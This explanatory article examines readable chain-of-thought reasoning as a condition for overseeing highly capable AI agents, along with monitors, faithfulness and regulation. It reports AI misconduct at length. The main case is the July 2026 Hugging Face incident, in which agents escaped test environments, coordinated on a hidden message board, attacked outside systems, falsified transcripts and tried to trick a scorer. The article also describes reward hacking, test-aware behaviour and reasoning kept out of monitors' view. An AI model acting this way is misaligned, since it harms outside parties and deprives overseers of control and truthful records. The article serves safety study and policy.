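# Human-readable reasoning as a condition for overseeing superhuman AI, and the problem of relying on one system

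## What there is to read inside an AI system, and what oversight means

In AI safety, human-readable reasoning is reasoning that an AI system writes out in words people can follow. Many researchers argue that developers should build or deploy highly capable AI agents only if people can read the agents' reasoning. Agents are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser. The proposal builds on the way today's language models solve hard problems, which is partly by writing out intermediate steps. Even if the text is perfectly readable, a system may reason about matters that no human is competent to judge, and a society that relies on only one such system has no independent second opinion.

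### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text. It first splits the text into tokens, short units such as a word, a fragment of a word or a digit, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes these lists. At each position in the text, each layer computes a new list from the lists that the layer below produced at that position and earlier ones. Researchers call the numbers computed along the way activations. Each layer computes them using the model's weights, typically billions of numbers that developers set through training and leave unchanged while the model is in use. The activations and weights are the model's internals.

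After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Each full pass through the layers therefore produces one token, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 passes. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes how the full sequence so far goes back in as input before each new token is produced. Nearly all leading systems share this design, the transformer.

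### Why one pass allows only a limited number of steps

A model's designers fix its number of layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for example, has 94. Layer 41 can use a result from layer 40, but layer 39 cannot, so a calculation in which every step needs the previous result soon runs out of layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a longer text lets a model do more computation in parallel, but no more steps in sequence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted elementary operations, such as a single addition or multiplication, and calculated upper bounds on how many four of Google's Gemma 3 models can perform in a row within one pass. The bounds range from 4,490 for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest, compared with the billions of operations that a pass performs in total.

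The calculation ((1 + 3) − (15 mod 7)) × 2, where "15 mod 7" is the remainder after dividing 15 by 7, shows the difference that writing makes. A model that writes out its working produces 1 + 3 = 4, then 15 mod 7 = 1, then 4 − 1 = 3, and finally 3 × 2 = 6. Once the 4 is in the text, it is part of the input to every later pass, so the model can use it in the subtraction with all its layers available again. A model that has to answer at once must produce the 6 as its very next token. Some of its layers have to work out the 4 and the 1, which can happen in parallel because neither depends on the other, then later layers have to turn these into 3, and still later ones into 6. Each further level of brackets adds another stage to the same pass.

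Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave thirteen models sums of this kind, with five to seven nested operations, and had them answer immediately. Qwen3-235B got 11.0% right, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 45.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 99.8%. The researchers warn against treating the figures as a ranking, because they could not control how each provider ran its model, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that examines advanced models. These problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for those that earlier models could solve.

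Extra layers do not seem to explain the improvement. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) measures the longest stretch of computation a model can perform without passing through text, and finds that it has grown only slowly in models with public weights. The paper also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of the company's present models, including Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4, a 2023 model. Newer models apparently accomplish much more within a similar number of sequential steps.

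Any given model still has this limit, which He and colleagues demonstrated with a task of adjustable length. In one version, a small transformer receives a list of 8 to 128 rearrangements of five objects and must give their combined effect. Models that wrote down the running result after each rearrangement solved lists of every length. When the researchers erased that text before the final answer, accuracy fell to chance, which is one in sixty. Models that answered without writing succeeded only on lists short enough for their number of layers, and adding layers let them solve longer lists. The researchers also erased the written steps of larger, publicly available models on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, and accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points.

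Theoretical results explain why writing out steps helps so much. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a model of fixed depth that writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that the steps add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but add a good deal if it grows in proportion to that length. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) compare the text to working memory, a place to keep intermediate results. The mathematics doesn't require these results to be in plain English, as He and colleagues note of their own theorems. People can usually read them because the models are trained on human writing.

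### Chain of thought, reasoning models and latent reasoning

A model's chain of thought, or written reasoning, is the text it produces while working on a task, before it acts or answers. Chain-of-thought reasoning began around 2022 as a way of phrasing requests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how step-by-step prompting raised accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, from 16% to 47%, and how adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" also helped on many problems.

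Developers have since trained this habit into what are called reasoning models. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes these as models that generate an explicit chain of thought before producing an answer. Developers first pretrain them to predict the next token across a vast body of mostly human text, then train them with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a scoring procedure rewards the successful attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. For reasoning models, the reward often depends only on the final answer, so the written steps can take any form that helps the model reach it.

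*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a paper from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, attributes most of the growth in capability since GPT-4 to written reasoning rather than to more reasoning within a single pass. That history is why so much of what capable models work out is available as text.

Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning that a model does internally instead of writing it out as text. GPT-5.5 does a modest amount of it when it answers a nested sum immediately. Some experimental designs go much further by feeding activations back into the model in place of tokens, so the model doesn't need to write anything between steps.

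### Three things an overseer can read

Someone who wants to know how a model reached a result can read its written reasoning, examine its internals, or ask it about itself. These sources differ in what they contain and who has access to them.

Written reasoning is the most convenient part of an AI system to read, since it is already in words. The developer of a commercial model can see all of it and decides how much to show users. Korbak and colleagues considered whether developers should show users the full text so that they could report problems, but declined to recommend for or against it. Public display might push companies to train the text to "look safe", which would make it worse evidence. The question hardly arises with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, because whoever runs it can read everything it writes. Access to the text doesn't guarantee that it is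 clear or that it matches the considerations that produced the answer.

A model's internals contain everything it computes, but as numbers that take special methods to read. One of the simplest methods is the probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a particular concept in the activations. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), a report for UK AISI based on interviews with 25 experts, finds that developers have begun to use probes in some products, while more advanced methods remain experimental. Far fewer people can read a model's internals than its text, because reading the internals requires the weights, which for most leading models only the developer and any outsiders it admits can access. The study of nested sums is typical. Baherwani and colleagues could question thirteen models through commercial interfaces, but they analysed the activations of only one, the open-weight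 Qwen3-235B. Outsiders may not even know how deep a closed model is. Redwood Research has proposed that independent evaluators verify companies' reports of depth through employee interviews and a whistleblower channel, without seeing the design itself.

Anyone who can send a model a message can ask it why it did something. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that asking a model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning behind its replies could improve monitoring. But a reply is new text written after the event, and a model can report only what it can detect about itself. Taylor and colleagues observe that undesired traits are usually much harder to catch when the model has no introspective awareness of them.

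An overseer can also watch a system from outside. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists a system's actions and the messages that AI systems exchange, as well as activations and chain of thought. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also mentions monitoring actions. An overseer needs a log of actions to establish what happened, but still has to infer why.

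### What human oversight consists of

UK AISI divides oversight into three tasks: auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it during use, and investigating incidents afterwards. Taylor and colleagues accordingly define oversight as the ability to detect undesired behaviours or properties. Human oversight in the full sense also requires that people can correct or stop the system when they find a problem. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) makes this point in passing when it lists the need "to be able to intervene" alongside knowing what a system is doing. Interventions range from blocking one response or sending it for closer review to retraining a model or shutting it down.

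Auditors have time and can construct test situations, but their results lose value if the model recognises a test and behaves differently. Monitoring has to keep pace with the system, and no human staff could read everything that thousands of agents write. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one advanced AI agent reviews the actions and written reasoning of another. Much of what is called human oversight is therefore done by software that alerts a human when something looks wrong. Investigators depend on surviving records and on whether the model is still available to examine.

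An incident in July 2026 shows how much oversight depends on what investigators can access. AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke out of their test environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later reported that its monitor for written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated on site for six days with Redwood Research. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reviews the published accounts of the evidence available to the investigators. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning, some of which the agents had altered in places, and the message board the agents had used to communicate. They could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its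 own researchers. Neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions activations or interpretability, so Henry infers that nobody examined the internals. This evidence is indirect, but if the inference is right, the inquiry had only one of the three sources, the written reasoning.

### What "superhuman" means

A system is superhuman at a task if it outperforms the best human experts at that task, so that they cannot check its work by redoing it. The same model can be superhuman at one task and mediocre at another. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reported that, by the end of 2025, UK AISI had found leading models far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology. A PhD-level expert is a lower bar than the best experts in a field, and the finding covers only parts of the two fields, but in those parts an ordinary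 specialist may already be unable to check the models' work well.

Most practical work on oversight concerns systems that have not reached that point. Taylor and colleagues treat scalable oversight, the question of whether oversight methods can become robust enough to train superhuman systems, as a separate subject. They rate how likely and how damaging each threat to oversight would be, but only for the period before AI fully automates AI research, and they exclude substantially superhuman systems.

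## Why readable reasoning is proposed as a safety requirement

Supporters of a readability requirement are mostly concerned with systems whose work people cannot check by redoing it. Their first premise is that people cannot judge such a system by its results alone. The second is that tests of its behaviour are weak evidence if it suspects it is being tested. The third is that hard tasks, including harmful ones, take long reasoning that has to pass through text. The fourth is that anyone who reads that text can find out what the system intends before it does damage. If all four premises hold, and no other method provides the same oversight, then nobody should build or deploy a highly capable agent whose reasoning people cannot read.

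Many people accept the premises but draw a milder conclusion. Most parts of the argument come from a 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues and from later OpenAI publications. The paper has about forty authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, UK AISI and other organisations.

### Judging an agent by its results

People routinely rely on work they could not do themselves. Few airline passengers understand aerodynamics, but they can see that planes arrive. This works if people can tell good results from bad ones early enough to act.

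A highly capable agent's output may not show how the agent produced it, but readable reasoning can. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent asked to recreate a software package. The agent got hold of the original, put a copy into its submission and received a high reward. A copy behaves just like the original, so the result didn't show what the agent had done. But the agent had noted in its written reasoning that it had taken the package, and had wondered whether that was allowed.

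Some results can be checked without seeing the reasoning behind them. A computer can verify a formal mathematical proof line by line, whoever or whatever wrote it. The premise is false for such work, and a requirement could reasonably exempt a system that produces nothing else. But the exemption would only cover tasks where someone can specify in advance exactly what counts as success, which the grading procedure in the software example was supposed to do. Agents that negotiate or manage computer systems also affect things that no one thought to check. In the essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) adds that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify, and that it becomes harder to tell exactly how capable models are as they overtake people in more respects.

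### Tests that a model may recognise

A developer can also put an agent into staged situations that offer a chance to misbehave, and see what it does. Pachocki thinks such empirical checks matter a great deal at present because no satisfactory theory predicts how a model will generalize from its training to new situations. But a staged test is informative about real use only if the model behaves the same way in both.

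Henry recounts a case that puts this in doubt. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. It misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80% it said it suspected it was being tested. Researchers then altered its activations in ways meant to weaken that awareness. Misbehaviour rose to 8 or 9% under some of these alterations but stayed between 0 and 5% under most. Random alterations had no such effect. These figures are not alarming in themselves. The model's predecessor had misbehaved in about 11% of cases, and Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Still, the original score of zero made the model look better behaved than it was when less suspicious.

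Tests can also make a model look far more dangerous than the product that customers use. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer infrastructure during the cybersecurity test in which the break-in had started. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that it has in ChatGPT.

One answer is to build more realistic tests. Another is to watch agents in actual use, although by then their mistakes have real consequences. Korbak and colleagues see written reasoning as a way to check the tests. It can show that a model recognised a test, provided the model wrote down its suspicion, or that the model failed only because of a bug in the testing software.

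### Hard tasks and written reasoning

A transformer can take only so many steps in one pass, so on a hard enough task it has to use its chain of thought as working memory, writing out intermediate results as text. Korbak and colleagues add that people can understand this text by default, and they call the two claims together the externalised reasoning property. They think the most severe harms would usually involve tasks this difficult, such as sabotage, or a system copying its own weights out of its developer's control without anyone noticing. A system would have to plan ahead and avoid detection to do either, and much of that plan would have to appear where a monitor could read it.

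Another, weaker reason for optimism is that models tend to reason in text out of habit, even when a task doesn't require it. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, adds that models struggle to suppress information in their reasoning even when instructed to. Habit is much less dependable than a need to reason in text, since further training could weaken it and a model with something to hide might override it. The position paper acknowledges that nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far comes from need and how much from habit.

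The Hugging Face incident fits the premise well. OpenAI found that the agents mainly responsible used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the record of a single agent's run was often many millions of tokens long.

Korbak and colleagues themselves list the main objections to the premise. Some dangerous acts may take hardly any reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work. For example, an agent that already controls a company's payments could send money to the wrong account without an elaborate plan. A model might also write out the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part in its activations. And as models become able to do more complex reasoning internally, fewer tasks will require them to write it out.

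That last change has come quickly, as GPT-6 Astra's results without written working show. The premise is best read as a description of recent models, and it may not hold for later ones. This is part of the reason for wanting a requirement, since no rule would be needed to preserve text if models were always going to need it.

### Reading intent before the damage

Models that misbehave often write down what they are about to do. Korbak and colleagues quote phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" from published experiments. In another experiment, a model wrote that it was transferring money because of instructions on a website.

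In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested whether software could pick up such signs. They monitored OpenAI's o3-mini during programming tasks for reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way that the designers did not intend. A monitor that read the model's reasoning could be far more effective than one that checked only its actions and outputs. GPT-4o worked well as the monitor, although it is weaker than o3-mini. This is encouraging for overseeing superhuman systems, because the overseer may not have to be as capable as the system it watches. But the gap between the two models was modest, and neither was superhuman in the relevant sense.

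The usual explanation for why a system would write down an incriminating plan is that training which rewards only the final answer puts direct pressure on that answer, but not on the reasoning, to look acceptable. Pachocki writes that OpenAI understood the value of keeping reasoning free of this pressure from the start, and that this was the main reason it hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model. A secondary aim was to stop competitors from training their own models on it.

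The explanation depends on developers continuing to leave the text alone. Even then, the text may not match the considerations that produced the answer, and researchers have tried to measure how closely it does. More basically, a warning helps only if someone acts on it. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* (2026), a commentary on the forum LessWrong, raises the concern that OpenAI may be mistaking measures against the symptoms of misalignment for a reduction in the misalignment itself. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. A monitor does not improve a model's aims, but it helps developers find out whether other efforts to improve them have worked. Pachocki considers that ability arguably more important at present than the alignment techniques themselves.

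### The Hugging Face incident

The events of summer 2026 have become the main case in this debate, partly because investigators could read so much of the agents' reasoning. In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models it did not intend to release. OpenAI reports that some of the agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service, and that some gained internet access. An internal team noticed this in late May. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but testing continued.

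In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. The leaders handling the outage did not understand the messages' significance, and cybersecurity tests resumed. On 8 July agents taking a test called ExploitGym set up a new message board. METR found that about 1,200 agents used it and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. OpenAI discovered the activity on 19 July, when a security alert flagged unusual use of credentials.

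Much of what investigators know about the agents' motives comes from their written reasoning. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task in the intended way. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", but continued. Others saw the same message board and declined to take part, one of them because the activity was "clearly unethical". A log of actions would show which agents attacked and which left, but not that some of the attackers had recognised that the attack might be unauthorized.

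The reasoning also contained earlier warnings. When OpenAI used its monitors to review the training of the main model involved, it found that complicated forms of cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had both become more common during one training run.

OpenAI used monitors that read written reasoning on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. The company estimates that monitoring would have given more than a day's warning, which METR did not set out to confirm. The estimate is for the system in place in late August. By then OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitor's ability to detect this type of behaviour in its review, so the estimate may overstate what a monitor would have achieved in July.

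An alert to the security team might not have stopped the agents either, because people had missed the importance of signs in May and June. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

METR acknowledged that transcripts are limited as evidence. Roughly 7% of those it evaluated contained falsified entries. All the examples it found were small and easy to spot, but it could not rule out that agents had successfully altered records elsewhere. The falsified entries concerned actions agents had supposedly taken, so they cast at least as much doubt on logs of actions as on written reasoning. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, often for mundane technical reasons.

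There was too much text for METR's three investigators to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of their own. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the perspective of the agents they were reviewing. One analyst agent described a malicious act without making clear that it was deceptive. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that they lied. Their work was also hard to check, because short excerpts were difficult to interpret without a lot of context.

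As Henry points out, nobody had tried monitoring in this case, so the incident doesn't show that monitoring fails. It is therefore direct evidence for switching monitors on and making sure that people respond to them. It supports a readability requirement less directly, since these agents' reasoning was readable and no one read it in time. But if the same agents had reasoned entirely in their activations, a monitor for written reasoning would have had nothing to flag, and METR would have had to infer their motives from messages and actions.

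### How strict the requirement should be

Korbak and colleagues recommend that companies develop tests for monitorability, publish the results with each model and use them in decisions about training and deployment. If a model becomes less monitorable during training, for example, its developer might go back to an earlier version. They also say that a developer might reasonably accept a slight loss of monitorability if rewarding good reasoning steps made the model much better aligned. They recommend monitoring only as an addition to other safety research, and they warn that a firm commitment to preserve it in its current form could block better methods.

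The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, goes somewhat further in its brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). It calls monitorability a key safety feature and says that developers should prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long sequences of steps, at least until interpretability offers similar insight. It also suggests that a company might forgo a slight improvement in a model's capability if the change made the reasoning much harder to read. But the preference about architectures holds only "all else equal", and the Forum adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. A company could therefore follow the brief and still build a model that reasons without text, if it thought the advantages large enough.

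Pachocki proposes a broader condition, confidence in safety, and would make continued AI development depend on it. OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking how its models behave beyond their training has been reading their written reasoning, but Pachocki acknowledges that the company is becoming less able to rely on this. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain AI progress, and wants "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which independent auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Pachocki thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Confidence in safety need not come from text, and OpenAI is also working on monitors that have direct access to a model's activations.

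O'Keefe and Winter (2026) make a legal case for readable reasoning in *Suspicious Minds*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. They open with the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents involving agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including one in which an Anthropic agent submitted a false tip to a real police department. Their title states that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and the line beneath it reads, "Advances in AI capabilities cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability." Legal responsibility often depends on what someone knew or intended. If an agent causes harm and its reasoning is unreadable, it is harder to tell whether the harm was accidental or deliberate, and whether the developer could have foreseen it. Courts would need a readable record after an incident even if monitoring never prevented one.

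Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a related case about models' internals in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that people should understand AI systems before those systems become overwhelmingly powerful, and set Anthropic the goal of interpretability that can reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, which is now less than a month away. In January 2026 the Forum judged that interpretability could not yet replace reading a model's written reasoning. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". On this evidence the goal is still some way off, so the Forum's "until" matters more than it may have seemed.

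An outright ban on building or deploying highly capable agents with unreadable reasoning is stricter than anything Korbak and colleagues, the Forum or Pachocki propose. O'Keefe and Winter's wording comes closest to it. OpenAI has adopted a different strict rule for itself. Since the incident, it has required monitoring of written reasoning in all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in Astra's class, the rule also covers all other use with tools. It requires the company to monitor what its models write, but not to stop if they write less.

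### Objections to an outright rule

An outright rule would reduce models' capability, and the size of the loss depends on what the rule forbids. A ban on architectures that reason in activations instead of text would currently sacrifice little, because nearly all leading models already rely on written reasoning for their hardest work. The loss would grow if one of the experimental designs turned out to be much better. A stricter rule that limited how much any model can work out without writing would sacrifice far more. Pachocki attributes part of the recent decline in monitorability to better pretraining, which makes ordinary models much smarter even when they write nothing. To comply with the stricter rule, a company might therefore have to hold back the general improvement of its models, including those it wants for defence against attacks by other AI systems. Pachocki regards the need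 for such defences as the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Even without a rule, however, a company may have to delay a model it cannot monitor. OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after the incident, at what it calls significant cost.

Competition is harder to answer. If one company gives up an advantage and its rivals take it, the most capable agents will still be unreadable, and the careful company will have less influence over them. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, says that after details of changes to Astra's architecture leaked, Pachocki hurried to head off misunderstandings that might start a "race to the bottom on monitorability". OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of the models in the incident soon, so one company's private promise is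 weak protection. Pachocki proposes international coordination and shared standards, with voluntary slowdowns until those exist. A rule that covered only the few leading developers would still help somewhat, because they build the most capable systems first and others would gain time to prepare. Someone would also have to verify compliance, and outsiders cannot currently see how a closed model is built.

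Monitoring agents' actions is clearly worthwhile, but it is a poor reason to give up on reading their reasoning. Some critics prefer to monitor actions because harm comes from actions and not from thoughts, and the Hugging Face incident partly supports them. OpenAI later ran its automatic reviewer on a set of the agents' transcripts and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. An alert about the use of credentials finally exposed the agents' activity in July, but only eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began. Many steps in a long plan also look innocent to a reviewer who doesn't know their purpose. The experiment by Baker and colleagues also suggests that monitoring actions alone is not enough, at least for catching cheating on programming tasks. The difficulty would probably grow with a superhuman agent, since a human reviewer might not understand what an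 action was for.

The most serious objection for lawmakers is that a requirement may reward the appearance of readability. A company that needs a good score to sell its model has a strong incentive to train the model's reasoning until it scores well. The text might then become clear and reassuring while revealing less about how the model reached its answer. For the same reason, the Forum advises developers not to train reasoning to "look nice" and declines to recommend that they publish it. A ban on such training would reduce the pressure but not remove it. Korbak and colleagues note that if developers repeatedly use a monitor to find and fix flaws in their training tasks, they may over time favour models whose cheating the monitor misses, even though they never reward the text itself.

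A better requirement would test whether the text is useful as well as readable. The paper suggests altering a model's reasoning to see whether its answer changes, or having the model misbehave in a staged setting and counting how often a monitor catches it. Tests that the developer neither designs nor sees in advance would be harder to train for. This is an argument against crude rules, but it doesn't settle whether regulators could keep a good test secret for long.

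### What laws and policies ask for

The European Union comes closest to treating readable reasoning as a matter of law. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) sets out how developers of the most powerful models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It gives "achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning" as one example of an emerging safety measure. Another example is filtering out training data that might make a model's written reasoning unfaithful. Developers choose measures that suit the risk, so the code does not require either.

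Its reporting duties are more specific. Before putting a model on the market, a developer must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The report must cover important changes in the risks, and one of the code's examples is that "the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans". Constantin (2026) observes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that this turns Korbak and colleagues' 2025 request into an official filing. The developer can send the report through a secure channel, which avoids some of the pressure of publishing the reasoning.

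The code could also have a stronger, indirect effect. A developer must explain why it considers a model's risks acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail. If one of those conditions occurs, the developer must update the report, and it may continue with the model only while the risks remain acceptable. If its explanation depended on reading the model's reasoning and it could no longer do so, it would need a different explanation or new safeguards. Without them, it might have to withdraw the model. But the code lets the developer choose whether its explanation depends on readable reasoning.

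The code also tells developers to give independent evaluators adequate access to the model, for example to its activations and chains of thought, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Companies do not have to sign the code. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may show in other ways that they comply with the Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. There is also a gap for models that companies use only internally. The Next Web notes that OpenAI never meant to sell the research model that did most of the work in the Hugging Face incident, and that Europe's reporting rules may not cover it.

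Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws on the most capable models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Companies must disclose how they manage risks and what has gone wrong, but their models do not have to reason in text. The laws could still reveal a loss of readability if a company's published framework relied on monitoring. Much depends on how officials apply them, and in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues expect California's choices to influence policy well beyond the state. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and auditors might ask for evidence that monitoring works.

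Several proposals in Congress would go further on disclosure or enforcement. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, describes a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. A separate Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies, override state AI laws, and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. An outright readability rule would need that kind of power to block models, but officials would still have to decide whether unreadable reasoning makes a model unsafe.

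The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced on 23 July 2026, addresses monitoring more directly. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the act would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on government orders. They would also have to report certain events, including a model hiding its capabilities or actions from monitoring, but only if the events occurred outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack grew out of a structured test, so a company might argue that it did not have to report a similar incident.

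The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) describes METR's proposed rules for investigating incidents. Outside investigators would have complete transcripts and be able to interview staff, run every model involved, and search the training data for similar behaviour. This access would have filled some of the gaps in METR's own inquiry, because METR could not question the main model. It would also let investigators test a model's written reasoning by comparing it with how the model behaves when they recreate the situation.

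## Legible, faithful and monitorable: what written reasoning can show

A rule that a model's reasoning must be readable could require that people can follow the text (legibility), that the text matches how the model reached its answer (faithfulness), or that an observer can use the text to tell what the model is doing (monitorability). Written reasoning can have one of these properties and lack another, so a good result on a legibility test, for example, is weak evidence that the text is faithful.

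### What the three words mean

Written reasoning is legible if a human reader can follow its words and steps. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) counts text that a person can follow as legible even if it is confused or leads nowhere.

Written reasoning is faithful if it matches the considerations that produced the answer. No text could describe the billions of operations behind each token, so in practice researchers ask whether the reasoning includes the considerations that mattered most. Deciding which those are is partly a matter of judgement.

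Monitorability is how well an observer can tell, from the available evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is misbehaving. OpenAI stresses that monitorability depends on the observer as well as the system, since a more capable monitor can learn more from the same text. It also depends on what the observer is looking for, since the same text might show clearly that a model is cheating on a test but contain no trace of a bias that affected its answer.

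Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. A model that would otherwise have chosen A switches to C and writes a tidy paragraph about why the chemistry supports C. The paragraph is legible, but it rationalises a choice the model made because of the remark, so it doesn't show a reader whether the model defers to authority.

Written reasoning can also be faithful but hard to read. An agent repairing a program might write "t4 flk, skip, grn, rpt ok", meaning that the fourth test is unreliable, so it will skip that test to make the results look good and report success. Real agents sometimes write in a similar way. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, mention that an OpenAI report on misaligned agents printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' own reasoning, presumably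 because readers would have struggled with the original.

Written reasoning can also be incomplete, or even untrue, and still reveal misconduct. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, from August 2025, describes a hypothetical model that is given a very hard mathematics problem and a clue reading "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it was supposed to multiply 8 and 2 "in a dream", wonders what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23. The story about the dream is false, but the sum has nothing to do with the problem, so anyone checking for cheating has enough evidence to detect it.

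Harmless omissions are much more common. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor can still follow the calculation if it can supply that step itself. For this reason OpenAI aims for monitorability and cares about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitorability. That makes sense for a company trying to catch misconduct, but a court or a patient who wants the real reasons for a decision also needs the reasoning to be faithful.

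### Reasoning that does the work and reasoning that decorates

A model that needs its text as working memory has to write something that helps it reach the answer. If it could have answered immediately, the text may not contribute to the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested which was happening in two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used probes to predict the final answer from the model's activations while it was still writing, and compared these predictions with those of a monitor that could read only the text so far.

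On easy questions from MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, the probes could identify the answer far earlier than the monitor could. The models had apparently reached an answer but kept writing as if they hadn't. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, more of the reasoning was genuine. Stopping the models as soon as a probe identified the answer with high confidence shortened the text by up to 80% on MMLU but only up to 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Passages in which a model changed course appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probes also showed a large shift, so those passages seem to reflect real uncertainty.

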